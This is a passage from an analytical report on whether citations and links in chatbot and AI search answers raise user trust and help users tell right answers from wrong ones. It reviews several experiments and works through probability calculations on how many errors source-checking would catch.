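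A stronger objection to not checking is that users don't know *p*. People who never check have little chance to learn how often a chatbot errs, and they may come to believe its answers are reliable because they haven't caught any errors. Reeves reports that around a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode about once a month ended their search there, compared with almost 40% of daily users. He attributes the difference to complacency. That may be right, but Ipsos compared different people at one time, so daily users may instead be people who ask simpler questions or who had less need of websites to begin with.

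Even where not checking sources is reasonable, it weakens the claim that they let people judge answers for themselves. According to The Decoder, Google has argued in a legal dispute that people can simply verify the source. They can, but a chatbot is useful mainly because it saves them from reading the pages. If it makes sense to leave the links closed for most answers, those answers have to be reliable without users checking them.

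Wikipedia's readers have some protection that chatbot users lack. If one person opens a reference and finds that it doesn't support the article, they can correct the text, and later readers benefit without opening the reference themselves. A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each person. If a voter notices that the chatbot gave a wrong deadline and closes the window, the next voter who asks may get the same wrong date.

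## What the presence of citations does to trust

Most users see the links but don't open them, so a link could change how credible an answer seems to people who never read the linked page. Researchers can test this by showing people the same answer with and without links.

### The same answer with and without references

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment in March and April 2024 with 4,927 US adults recruited online. Each participant read answers to nine queries. Five were about policy, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime, and the other four were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change. All the answers came from Google's AI Overviews.

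Li and Aral randomly assigned the participants to six groups, which saw the same text presented in different ways. One group of 814 people saw the plain text and learned that AI had written it. Another, of 785, saw it with clickable references. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The trust score is the average of these five ratings, with the bias rating reversed, so it partly measures how objective people thought the answer was. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

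The table shows how each presentation changed the average ratings compared with the plain AI answer.

| What participants saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| References with links | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| The text presented as an ordinary search result | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| The percentage of users who found such answers helpful | +0.018 | +0.022 |
| An explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 | +0.011 |
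| Colours marking certain and uncertain statements | −0.157 | −0.179 |

References raised trust slightly, by the equivalent of one rating in eleven going up by a point. This effect is less certain than it first appears, because the main analysis treats 44,343 ratings as independent although each participant gave nine. Li and Aral also ran a more cautious test, reshuffling the group assignments 500 times. Chance alone produced a difference as large as the observed one about 3% of the time for trust and 4% for sharing. The small gain from presenting the text as ordinary search was no longer statistically significant in this test.

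### Broken and irrelevant links

To find out whether the quality of the references mattered, Li and Aral made a second version of seven of the nine answers, with one link replaced by a faulty one. The faulty link was broken in five of these answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each person in the reference group saw some answers in the original version and some in the altered version.

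Trust was only 0.021 points lower when an answer contained a faulty link, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the true loss is unlikely to be much more than 0.05, or about half the increase in trust from including references. The result for irrelevant links is much less certain because it is based on only two questions.

This is good evidence that one bad link among several does little to reduce trust. It doesn't show that people would trust an answer whose links were all bad, because nobody in the experiment saw one. A broken link usually looks like a working one until someone clicks it. People shown references spent about six seconds longer on each page and clicked slightly more often, especially on the first question. But those whose first answer contained a faulty link didn't trust it significantly less, so there is no sign that they noticed.

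Li and Aral left the other two answers unaltered because Google had already got them wrong. The answer on fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for *deflation*, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly increased trust in this answer. This example is more worrying than the altered links because the text was wrong and the title of the cited article revealed the mistake.

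### Whose trust rose, and on what questions

References significantly raised trust on three of the nine questions: inflation, whether AI would replace jobs, and whether civilian oversight of the police affects crime. The effect wasn't significant for gun control, immigration, taxes, health care, vaccines or climate change. People may already have firm opinions on several of those subjects, which would make a link less influential, but the experiment didn't test this.

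References raised trust more for people without a college degree than for those with one, for people outside the technology industry than for those in it, and for Democrats than for Republicans. In each case, the group whose trust rose more had trusted AI answers less to begin with. In their conclusion, Li and Aral also describe people with little experience of AI as more susceptible to references. Their results don't support this, since the effect didn't differ significantly with how often people used AI.

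### Marking the uncertain statements

Green highlighting marked statements for which Google had found similar content on the web, and orange marked those for which it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and some had only orange. Trust was 0.338 points lower when participants saw only orange, which accounts for most of the average drop of 0.157 points.

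Li and Aral conclude that highlighting an AI's confidence, whether high or low, makes people less willing to trust its answer. The experiment can't show this for high confidence, which was marked in green, because no one saw an answer with only green highlighting. People may also have been right to trust the answers less, since Li and Aral used orange for claims on which they had found conflicting evidence. A company that designed its chatbot to maximize trust would add links, even if a few were broken, and remove the warnings.

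Many more people now see such answers. According to *The Rise of AI Search*, AI Overviews were available in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025.

### When people ask their own questions

Everyone in Li and Aral's experiment read the same nine answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues instead let 303 participants ask ten questions each on any topic. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

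The researchers randomly gave each participant answers with zero, one or five citations. They found the valid citations by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer, so the answer was not based on them. Some participants instead got random citations taken from other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and hovering over it showed the web address.

| Citations per answer | Average trust, out of 10 |
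|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations did not raise trust any more than one did. Ding and colleagues suggest that a single well-chosen source may be enough to convince a reader that an answer is correct.

After adjusting for age, education, politics and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that a citation added 0.39 points to trust and that making it random took away 0.27. A random citation would therefore still add about 0.13. According to the paper's abstract, trust increased even when citations were random, but 0.13 is small compared with the margin of error. The researchers report only one direct comparison, between answers without citations and answers whose random citations people had looked at, and it showed no significant difference.

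Participants checked the citations in 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.77%. A check counted if they moved the mouse over the citation number and could see the address, even if they didn't open the page. Of the participants who saw five citations, 58% checked at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw a single citation.

### Where the two experiments disagree

Both experiments found that citations raise trust. Li and Aral found no significant difference in trust between answers with valid links and those with invalid links, but Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones.

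Part of the explanation may be that Ding and colleagues replaced every citation with a random one, while Li and Aral replaced one link per answer. A web address about gardening under an answer about the moon is also easier to spot than a broken link.

However, participants could recognise a random citation only by hovering over it, which they did for about one cited answer in ten. If random citations lowered trust only in those answers, trust in them would have had to fall by nearly three points to produce an average loss of 0.27. But answers whose random citations people had looked at averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below cited answers in general. Seeing one random citation might have made people wary of the rest, but their ratings of later answers didn't fall significantly.

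The penalty for random citations may be partly due to chance. Different people saw the random and valid citations, and the two groups had only 87 and 110 members. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes differences between groups look more certain than they are. Li and Aral's comparison is more reliable on this point because each participant rated answers of both types.

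### Do people distrust what they check?

People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues expected this from the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone means not monitoring them. A reader who trusts an answer doesn't inspect its sources, just as a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't watch the repair.

On that account, low trust leads to checking. But the same association would appear if checking lowered trust, for instance because people saw an address that had nothing to do with their question. It could also appear if a strange or difficult question made people both doubt the answer and look at its source. Participants gave their rating after they had the chance to check, so the data can't show which came first.

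If checking sources lowers trust, a company that wants trusting users has a commercial reason to make sources harder to inspect. If doubt leads users to check instead, hiding the sources would leave the doubt in place and remove a way to resolve it. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by asking a randomly chosen group to open the sources before rating an answer.

### Votes for longer lists of sources

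In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a website where two unnamed models with web search answered the same question and the user voted for the better answer. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models over seven weeks in spring 2025.

They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength *s* for each AI model from how often it wins. To measure the effect of a feature such as the number of citations, they added a term for how much the two answers differ on it. The probability that answer *A* beats answer *B* is then

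$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+\beta d)}},$$

where *d* is the difference on a standardised scale and *β* is the weight that voters seem to give it. For the number of citations *β* was 0.209. If two models are equally strong and one answer has one standard unit more citations, it should win about 55% of the votes. Length mattered more, with a *β* of 0.334, which corresponds to 58%.

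The researchers then used a language model to classify the citations in about 800 conversations by whether the cited page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters favoured both almost equally. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

This is limited evidence about trust. Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational", and an answer with many citations usually makes many claims, so voters may like the claims themselves. Many of the irrelevant pages were on a related subject or came close to supporting the claim, so voters would have had to read them to notice that they didn't support it. People also prefer answers for reasons other than trust.

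Even so, the votes could affect how developers build chatbots. Miroyan and colleagues suggest using them to train models that predict human preferences. Developers can then use those models to train chatbots. This training would reward a chatbot almost as much for an irrelevant link as for a supporting one, unless the developer also rewarded accurate citation.

*SciArena* (2025) describes a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, where the number of citations influenced votes less and people clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Answers about research may attract voters who know the papers or have more reason to look them up.

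### What newer experiments found

A larger experiment than Li and Aral's found no clear gain from showing sources. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults who use AI at least monthly a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw source icons under the answer, others saw a statement of how confident the chatbot was, and others saw neither.

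Answers with source icons received more trust than answers with a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than answers with no indicator. This doesn't contradict Li and Aral, because an effect as small as the one they measured would probably not have shown up here. The source-icon and no-indicator groups had only about 1,000 participants in total, and each participant gave a single rating. A screenshot also has no working links, so any trust that comes from being able to click would be missing.

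Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was correct and asked again, and the differences between the indicators disappeared. Among people who had seen a confidence statement, trust rose by about half a point out of five when the answer was right and fell by 1.4 when it was wrong. In everyday use nobody tells users whether the answer is correct, so a first impression from a row of icons may last much longer than it did in the experiment.

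Sources can also help users trust the better answer, if they accurately reflect the quality of the answer. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) gave people pairs of answers, one good and one deliberately weaker, and asked which they trusted more. They then showed the same pairs with added information, such as the passages behind the good answer and a warning that the weaker one had "no traceable origin", or a note on what an answer left out. People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw this information and in 165 afterwards.

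Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. The experiment also guaranteed that the information was truthful, which no chatbot can do. Participants' comments suggest that sources matter mainly for factual questions. One wrote, "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". If that attitude is common, links will do little to persuade people that an answer to a political question is fair, or to make them suspicious of an unfair one.

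How a citation displays its evidence may also matter. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), users could point at a citation to see the steps of the data analysis behind a claim. With these citations, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate.

### Why a link might raise trust

Ding and colleagues explain the effect partly by social proof, the tendency to accept something because other people appear to accept it. A citation suggests that someone besides the chatbot stands behind the claim. That suggestion may be false, as it was in their experiment, where the random pages were about something else. If social proof were the only cause, people should trust an answer with five sources more than an answer with one, unless the first source produces nearly all of the effect.

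People may also be reassured because they *could* check. A restaurant with an open kitchen may seem cleaner even to diners who never look in. This explanation fits Baier's account and would explain why links can raise trust among people who don't open them. It would also explain why Li and Aral's broken links did so little harm, since a broken link that nobody tries seems to offer the same chance to check as a working one.

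People may also take a link as a sign of effort. One of eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said a link makes it seem that the chatbot "actually went in and did research to formulate this answer". That inference is sound for a person who has read the pages they cite, but much weaker for a model that may have seen only a search result or added the link afterwards.

Users may also trust an answer because they trust the publisher it cites, as the publishers' association AOP argues in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026). In the votes that Miroyan and colleagues collected, voters favoured answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media and tended to reject those that cited Wikipedia, a pattern that doesn't fit a simple ranking by reputation. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia's articles are often too broad for the question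 or not current enough.

These explanations can all be true at once, and the experiments so far don't separate them. A new experiment could show some people the sources' names without links and others links without names. The first group would trust the answers more if reputation mattered most, and the second group would if working links mattered most.

### When trusting a cited answer is reasonable

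A reader can rationally trust an answer more because it has a citation, even without opening the source. Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's answers are right, and that 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones have citations. Then about 84% of the cited answers are right, compared with about 57% of the uncited ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a citation | 720 | 140 | 860 |
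| Without a citation | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 860 answers with a citation, 720 are right. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{cited})=\frac{0.9\times0.8}{0.9\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx0.84.$$

In this example, a reader who sees a citation should therefore raise their estimate that the answer is right from 80% to about 84%. A missing citation should change the estimate more, lowering it to 57%, because only 80 of the 140 answers without one are right.

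By this standard, people in the experiments didn't obviously overreact to citations. If we treat the trust scale as a probability from 0% to 100%, citations raised trust by about 1.5 percentage points in Li and Aral's study and about 4 in the study by Ding and colleagues. The conversion is crude, since a trust rating isn't a probability, but it suggests that the average user gives a citation roughly the weight it would deserve in the example.

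It can also be reasonable to trust valid and invalid links equally before opening them, because a reader who can't tell them apart can only judge them by how often cited answers from that system are right. It would be a mistake to trust the answer just as much after opening a page that doesn't support it.

The defence holds only if right answers carry citations more often than wrong ones. If 90% of both carry them, a cited answer is still 80% likely to be right, the same as an uncited one, so the citation doesn't help a user decide whether to believe it. The same would happen if a company put a link under every answer, or if a model wrote its answers from memory and then attached a plausible source to each. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that attaching sources afterward can create "a misleading facade of credibility".

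Readers may have learned to trust citations from books and articles, where a citation is usually better evidence that a claim is sound. A scholar who cites a paper has normally spent time finding it, and one who invents a reference risks being found out. A chatbot can add a link with almost no effort, and most users never open it, so wrong answers can easily have links too.

A citation could even be a reason for less trust. Chatbots tend to search when a question is recent or obscure, and they may also make more mistakes on such questions. If a chatbot got 80% of its answers right, and cited sources for 80% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, an answer with a citation would have a 78% chance of being right. Users can't tell whether a citation makes their chatbot's answer more or less likely to be right. Its developer could find out by asking it questions with known answers, then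 publish how often the right and wrong ones carry citations.

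## Whether sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones

Even if a developer published how often its cited answers were right, users would still have to judge whether a particular answer was right. Researchers can't measure how well users do this from records of ordinary chatbot use, because nobody has marked which answers were wrong. They therefore prepare right and wrong answers, assign them to participants at random, and record which ones participants accept.

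### How researchers score reliance

Most of these experiments measure the share of right answers that people accept, *a<sub>R</sub>*, and the share of wrong answers that they accept, *a<sub>W</sub>*. The difference between the two shows how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepts every answer or rejects every answer scores zero.

The share of decisions that people get right, *A*, also depends on *p*, the share of answers that the chatbot gets right:

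$$A=p\,a_R+(1-p)(1-a_W).$$

If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts all its answers will also be right 90% of the time, even if they can't spot any errors. A high overall score can therefore hide complete overreliance, so it helps to look at right and wrong answers separately.

Researchers also make their chatbots wrong more often than real ones, because otherwise they would have too few errors to study. In most of the experiments below, the chatbot is wrong 30% to 50% of the time. This may make participants more suspicious than they would be in everyday use.

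### Hard questions, with and without links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. An invented chatbot called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

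| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The numbers are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

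When answers came without an explanation, people who had links accepted fewer wrong answers and somewhat more right ones, although the increase for right answers wasn't statistically significant by itself. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The results for links are good evidence that links can improve people's judgement, at least when the linked pages are sound.

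Adding links helps less when the answer comes with an explanation, as chatbot answers nearly always do. In that more realistic comparison (the second and fourth rows of the table), links cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%.

Links also made people more confident in their final answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, participants' confidence averaged 4.92 out of 7 without links and 5.43 with them.

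If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would make the correct decision 63% of the time with a bare answer, 69% with links, 72% with an explanation and 74% with both. By this measure, explanations would seem more useful than links, although they make people worse at catching errors. Someone who accepted every answer would be correct 90% of the time, more often than any of the four groups.

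### Who opened the links

When participants had links, they opened at least one about a quarter of the time. They did so about as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong. For answers without an explanation, the rates were 28.2% when Theta was right and 27.9% when it was wrong. For answers with an explanation, they were 25.0% and 22.1%. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened one every time.

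When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway. Most people who opened a link still answered incorrectly, even though they spent about twice as long on the question and the pages were mostly accurate.

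Theta's explanations for three of the 12 wrong answers contradicted themselves, so people could have spotted those errors without opening a source. In one, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People rejected 30.3% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 16.7% of those with a consistent one. Most people therefore accepted the wrong answer even when its explanation contradicted itself. The contradictions arose by accident in particular questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap in rejection rates.

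### Evidence that is already open

Following a link means leaving the answer, waiting for a page to load and finding the right passage. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that effort by putting the evidence in the same window as the answer. Its 208 participants judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, one of which was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. They could click on a box to reveal each of the two documents behind a verdict.

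Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was correct and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. This 38-point difference is far larger than any in Kim's experiment.

Easy access to the documents may not fully explain the result. Every participant had them, so the experiment had no comparison group without evidence. Participants could also reject the verdict by choosing to "do more research", which is easier than declaring it false. And their only task was to evaluate the AI, whereas someone at home wants an answer. The experiment does show that people will read evidence when it is close at hand and they have a reason to look.

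Explanations written by the AI made participants less likely to open every document. Of those who saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% did so, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw an explanation.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (November 2026) went further by showing people the evidence already open. Participants whose work involved data analysis rated ten statements about visitors to an online shop, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the statements, another also saw the computer code behind them, and a third saw the statements with citations and a panel showing each step of the analysis. Each of the two experiments had 90 people, 30 per group. All ten statements were correct in one experiment, and four were wrong in the other.

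| Average rating | Statements only | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims, when all ten were correct | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Correct claims, when four were wrong | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the claims rated the wrong ones higher than the correct ones. When people also saw citations, they rated the correct claims almost five points higher than the wrong ones on a seven-point scale, the clearest success in any of these experiments.

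However, the system had already found the errors. It marked each wrong claim in red, along with the step in the analysis that contradicted it, so participants only had to believe the mark. One wrong claim, for example, was that US visits were over 2,000 times Colombia's, when the true ratio was 1,844. Citations in an ordinary chatbot don't come with such warnings. They are more like the code display, which contained the evidence but left readers to find the mistake. People who saw code rated the wrong claims close to zero, which suggests that they were unsure.

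Marking the errors also led people to rate the chatbot as less reliable overall. People who saw the citations rated it 0.77, compared with 1.80 for people who saw the code, although both groups read the same four mistakes. A company that shows users where its chatbot went wrong may therefore look worse than a rival that doesn't.

Another detailed display had less effect. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that sets out the evidence for each claim in a chatbot's answers about scholarly papers. In a comparison, 26 people trusted the chatbot less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but didn't rely on it significantly less. They were doing a timed writing task, which may have left them little time to act on their doubts. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect on reliance.

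### When people can look anything up

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that searched the web, included links, and answered half of the questions correctly. Participants could also use a search engine or ask another chatbot, as people can at home. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Whether participants checked an answer depended far more on the person than on the answer. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, while 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots in general were much less likely to look. Whether the answer was wrong had no detectable effect on checking, and it had almost none on clicking in Kim's experiment.

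Only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people opened came from the chatbot's own links. Even people who checked a lot mostly ignored the displayed sources and searched for themselves.

People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more likely to end with the correct answer. Those who consulted other AI tools did better overall, but the benefit appeared when the first chatbot had been right and the second could confirm it. When the first chatbot was wrong, neither kind of checking was significantly associated with a correct answer. These are associations, and people may have searched more on questions they found difficult.

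The questions were also unusually hard to look up. Yazan and colleagues chose them because web pages gave conflicting or partly correct answers, and they took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading results. Searching would surely help more on an easy question, such as the date of an election.

### What a competent check involves

A page that supports an answer can be wrong or one-sided. Professional fact-checkers deal with this by lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about it. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched historians, fact-checkers and Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. Many of the historians and students stayed on the site and judged it by features such as its logo and domain name. The fact-checkers scanned it briefly, then opened new tabs to find out who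 was behind it.

Suppose a chatbot says that raising the minimum wage costs jobs and cites the website of a research institute. A competent check would go roughly as follows:

1. Find the passage that is supposed to support the claim, and compare the two. The study may cover only teenagers, or only one city.
2. Look at the date, and at whether later work has changed the result.
3. Search for the institute's name together with words such as "funding", and see what independent sites report about it.
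4. Look for a source that reached its conclusion from different evidence.

Checking a single claim this way takes several minutes. A voter checking a deadline on the election office's own site can skip most of the procedure. The full procedure matters for contested questions, where an objective answer is most valuable and a page that looks neutral may be run by one side.

Readers may lack the expertise to interpret what they find, or overestimate how much they have. In Yazan's experiment, people who considered themselves familiar with a topic were more likely to go along with the chatbot when it was wrong. People who scored higher on knowledge of how chatbots work, however, caught more of the errors.

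Even people who know the subject can miss a qualification in a long document. A paywall can prevent readers from comparing the answer with its source at all. The chatbot may have access to the full article through a licensing deal, while the reader sees only a headline and two sentences. The reader can then confirm only that the article exists and is on the right topic, a check that a misleading citation would also pass.

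Checking can even do harm when the answer and the sources share an error. One of Yazan's questions asked which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer at the time was Suriname, but the chatbot sometimes answered French Guiana, which is part of France. A table that lists territories alongside countries would seem to confirm the mistake. Soon after the experiment ended, the underlying data changed and the correct answer became Guyana, which left a previously correct page out of date.

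Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and others on news, in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable results. Lateral reading is meant to avoid this, but it depends on recognising which other pages are independent and competent, a skill that telling people to "check the sources" doesn't teach.

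### What different displays do, and what they cost

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three ways designers can reduce the work of checking. An AI system had filled in a table of facts from news articles about threatened animals, and about 30% of its entries were wrong. The 162 participants marked each entry correct or incorrect. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the entry, and a third had an explanation by a second AI.

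The study reports how often each group was right and how often it accepted an entry. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures by assuming that exactly 30% of the entries were wrong, so they are approximate.

| Evidence shown | Seconds per judgement | Right entries accepted | Wrong entries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 81% |
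| AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 41% |

Overall accuracy was between 81% and 86% in every group, with no significant difference, so it didn't show how poorly people judged wrong entries when they saw the AI explanations. Irons and colleagues had told the second AI to justify each entry, right or wrong, while participants believed it was checking the entries. If only one entry in ten had been wrong, the same accuracy rates on right and wrong entries would have put the AI explanation group first, with 92% of decisions correct. A company that measured only speed and overall accuracy would then choose the AI explanations, even though they led people to accept the most wrong entries.

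**Quoted passages** let people tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as the whole article did, and checking took three quarters as long. But passages leave out context, and some people rejected correct entries, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal, accuracy was lower with passages than with the full text, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

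The study excluded responses when people hadn't opened the evidence, so its results show how each display affects people who look at the evidence. Passages shown beside the answer have a further advantage, since readers don't have to decide to open a page. In Warren and colleagues' October 2026 study of factuality indicators, interviewees preferred excerpts for much the same reason. One liked seeing "exactly which part was taken from the source".

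An earlier experiment also suggests that retrieved passages help a little when an AI explanation is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who saw only a wrong explanation judged 35% of claims correctly, compared with 43% for people who also had the passages. The passages raised the time per claim from 1.0 to 2.7 minutes. Each group had only 16 people, so the eight-point gain is uncertain.

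**Highlighted text** saves time but may draw attention away from errors. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which the model highlights facts in the question and the matching parts of its reasoning. People judged an answer in about 47 seconds with highlights and 62 without. With highlights, they recognised 84% of correct answers, compared with 79% without, but they caught only 55% of incorrect ones, which was fewer than without highlights. A highlight marks a match the model found, which can look like proof that the reasoning is right. The result may not fully apply to citations, because these highlights link an answer to the question and not to a web page.

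**Hover previews** appear when the reader points at a reference. In the small study by Ouyang and Narechania, people pointed at ChatGPT's references at a rate of about 22% and clicked on them at about 12%, the highest rates for any of the nine chatbots. A preview could therefore reach more people than the page itself. But a preview with only a title and an address helps the reader judge the topic and the publisher, not whether the page contains the claim. Including the supporting passage would be more useful, although Ouyang and Narechania didn't test whether previews improve accuracy.

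**Labels of source quality** would take little time, but readers would have to trust whoever assigned them. None of these experiments tested such labels. *Show me the evidence* left out the publishers' names, and participants tried to infer how reliable each document was from its format, language and especially its use of statistics. A label could replace that guesswork, but a high rating could also make things worse by giving readers less reason to check whether the page supports the claim.

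**Factuality indicators** show how reliable an answer is meant to be, for instance with source icons or a label such as "high confidence". In the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, no indicator significantly changed how accurate people thought an answer was. They rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones 3.63, although one wrong answer gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high and another recommended watering a snake plant every day.

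When an indicator expressed confidence, labeling it "high" instead of "low" raised the accuracy rating by 0.15 points, about as much as the answer being correct. The researchers had assigned the levels without regard to whether the answer was right, so people gave a meaningless label about as much weight as everything they could tell from the answer itself. Relying on the label this much would help if it were well calibrated, but a bad label would do harm. Readers also have to learn what the label means. Some interviewees took 85% confidence as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of it that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already "double-checked", so there was no need to do so.

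**Automatic checking of claims** requires the least work from the reader. Google's Gemini app offers a "Double-check response" button that marks supported claims in green and doubtful ones in red, with links to sources. The red marks on wrong claims about the online shop show how effective this can be when the checker is right, but a mistaken check gives the user another unreliable answer to judge. Participants in *Show me the evidence* used more than a third of the AI's wrong verdicts even with the documents in the same window, and a reader who sees green may not look at the sources at all.

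Of these designs, quoted passages are best supported by evidence for ordinary factual questions. They make answers easier to check without telling the reader what to conclude. Marking contradictions could catch more errors, but only those the checker finds.

### How many wrong claims the links would catch

The share of wrong claims that users catch through the citations is

$$P(\text{cited})\times P(\text{opened})\times P(\text{page exposes the error})\times P(\text{user notices}),$$

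where each probability applies to the claims that passed the steps before it. The table follows 1,000 wrong claims through these steps.

| Step | Probability | Where it comes from | Claims remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim has a citation | 0.8 | Assumed | 800 |
| The user opens the page | 0.054 | ChatGPT sessions with a referral, from Shi and colleagues | 43 |
| The page exposes the error | 0.6 | Assumed | 26 |
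| The user notices | 0.7 | Assumed | 18 |

Users would catch about 18 of the 1,000 wrong claims (1.8%) and miss the other 982 unless they noticed them another way, such as from their own knowledge or a separate search.

The last two assumptions together mean that opening a page exposes an error 42% of the time. That figure isn't obviously too low, since people who opened a link in Kim's experiment reached the correct answer in only 37% of the cases where Theta was wrong, and some of them would have rejected Theta's answer without the link.

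Only the 0.054 comes from data, and applying it here is also an assumption. Shi and colleagues measured how often *sessions* led to a visit to another website, not how often people opened the page behind a particular claim. A session may contain dozens of claims and one click, which would make the rate per claim much lower. Sessions that showed no links lower the average, so the rate for claims with a citation could also be higher. The calculation also needs the rate for wrong claims, but the figure covers all sessions, and people might open the sources for wrong claims more or less often than those for right ones.

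The result is mainly useful for showing how much depends on whether people open the cited pages. If every claim had a citation, every page exposed the error and every reader noticed it, users would still catch only 5.4% of wrong claims, so better citations could at most triple the share they catch. If people opened 28% of the cited pages, roughly as in Kim's experiment when there was no explanation, they would catch 9.4% under the original assumptions about the other steps. If they opened 64%, they would catch about 22%. Putting the evidence in the answer could therefore help more than improving the cited pages.

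### Checking only the doubtful answers

Users could also catch more errors without opening more pages, by opening the right ones. Suppose that a share *e* of the cited claims is wrong, that people open a share *r* of all cited pages, and that they are *k* times as likely to open the page behind a wrong claim as behind a right one. The share of wrong claims whose page they open is then

$$o_W=\frac{k\,r}{1-e+k\,e}.$$

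The next table assumes that 10% of claims are wrong and keeps the total opening rate at 5.4%.

| How likely people are to open the page behind a wrong claim, compared with a right one | Wrong claims opened | Wrong claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Equally likely | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Five times as likely | 19.3% | 6.5% |
| Ten times as likely | 28.4% | 9.5% |

Someone whose doubts were well placed could catch more than three times as many errors as someone who checked at random with the same effort. A reader ten times as likely to check a wrong answer as a right one would catch as many errors as someone who opened five times as many pages at random. But a reader who doubted answers that were surprising but true, and accepted ones that were plausible but false, would do worse than one who clicked at random.

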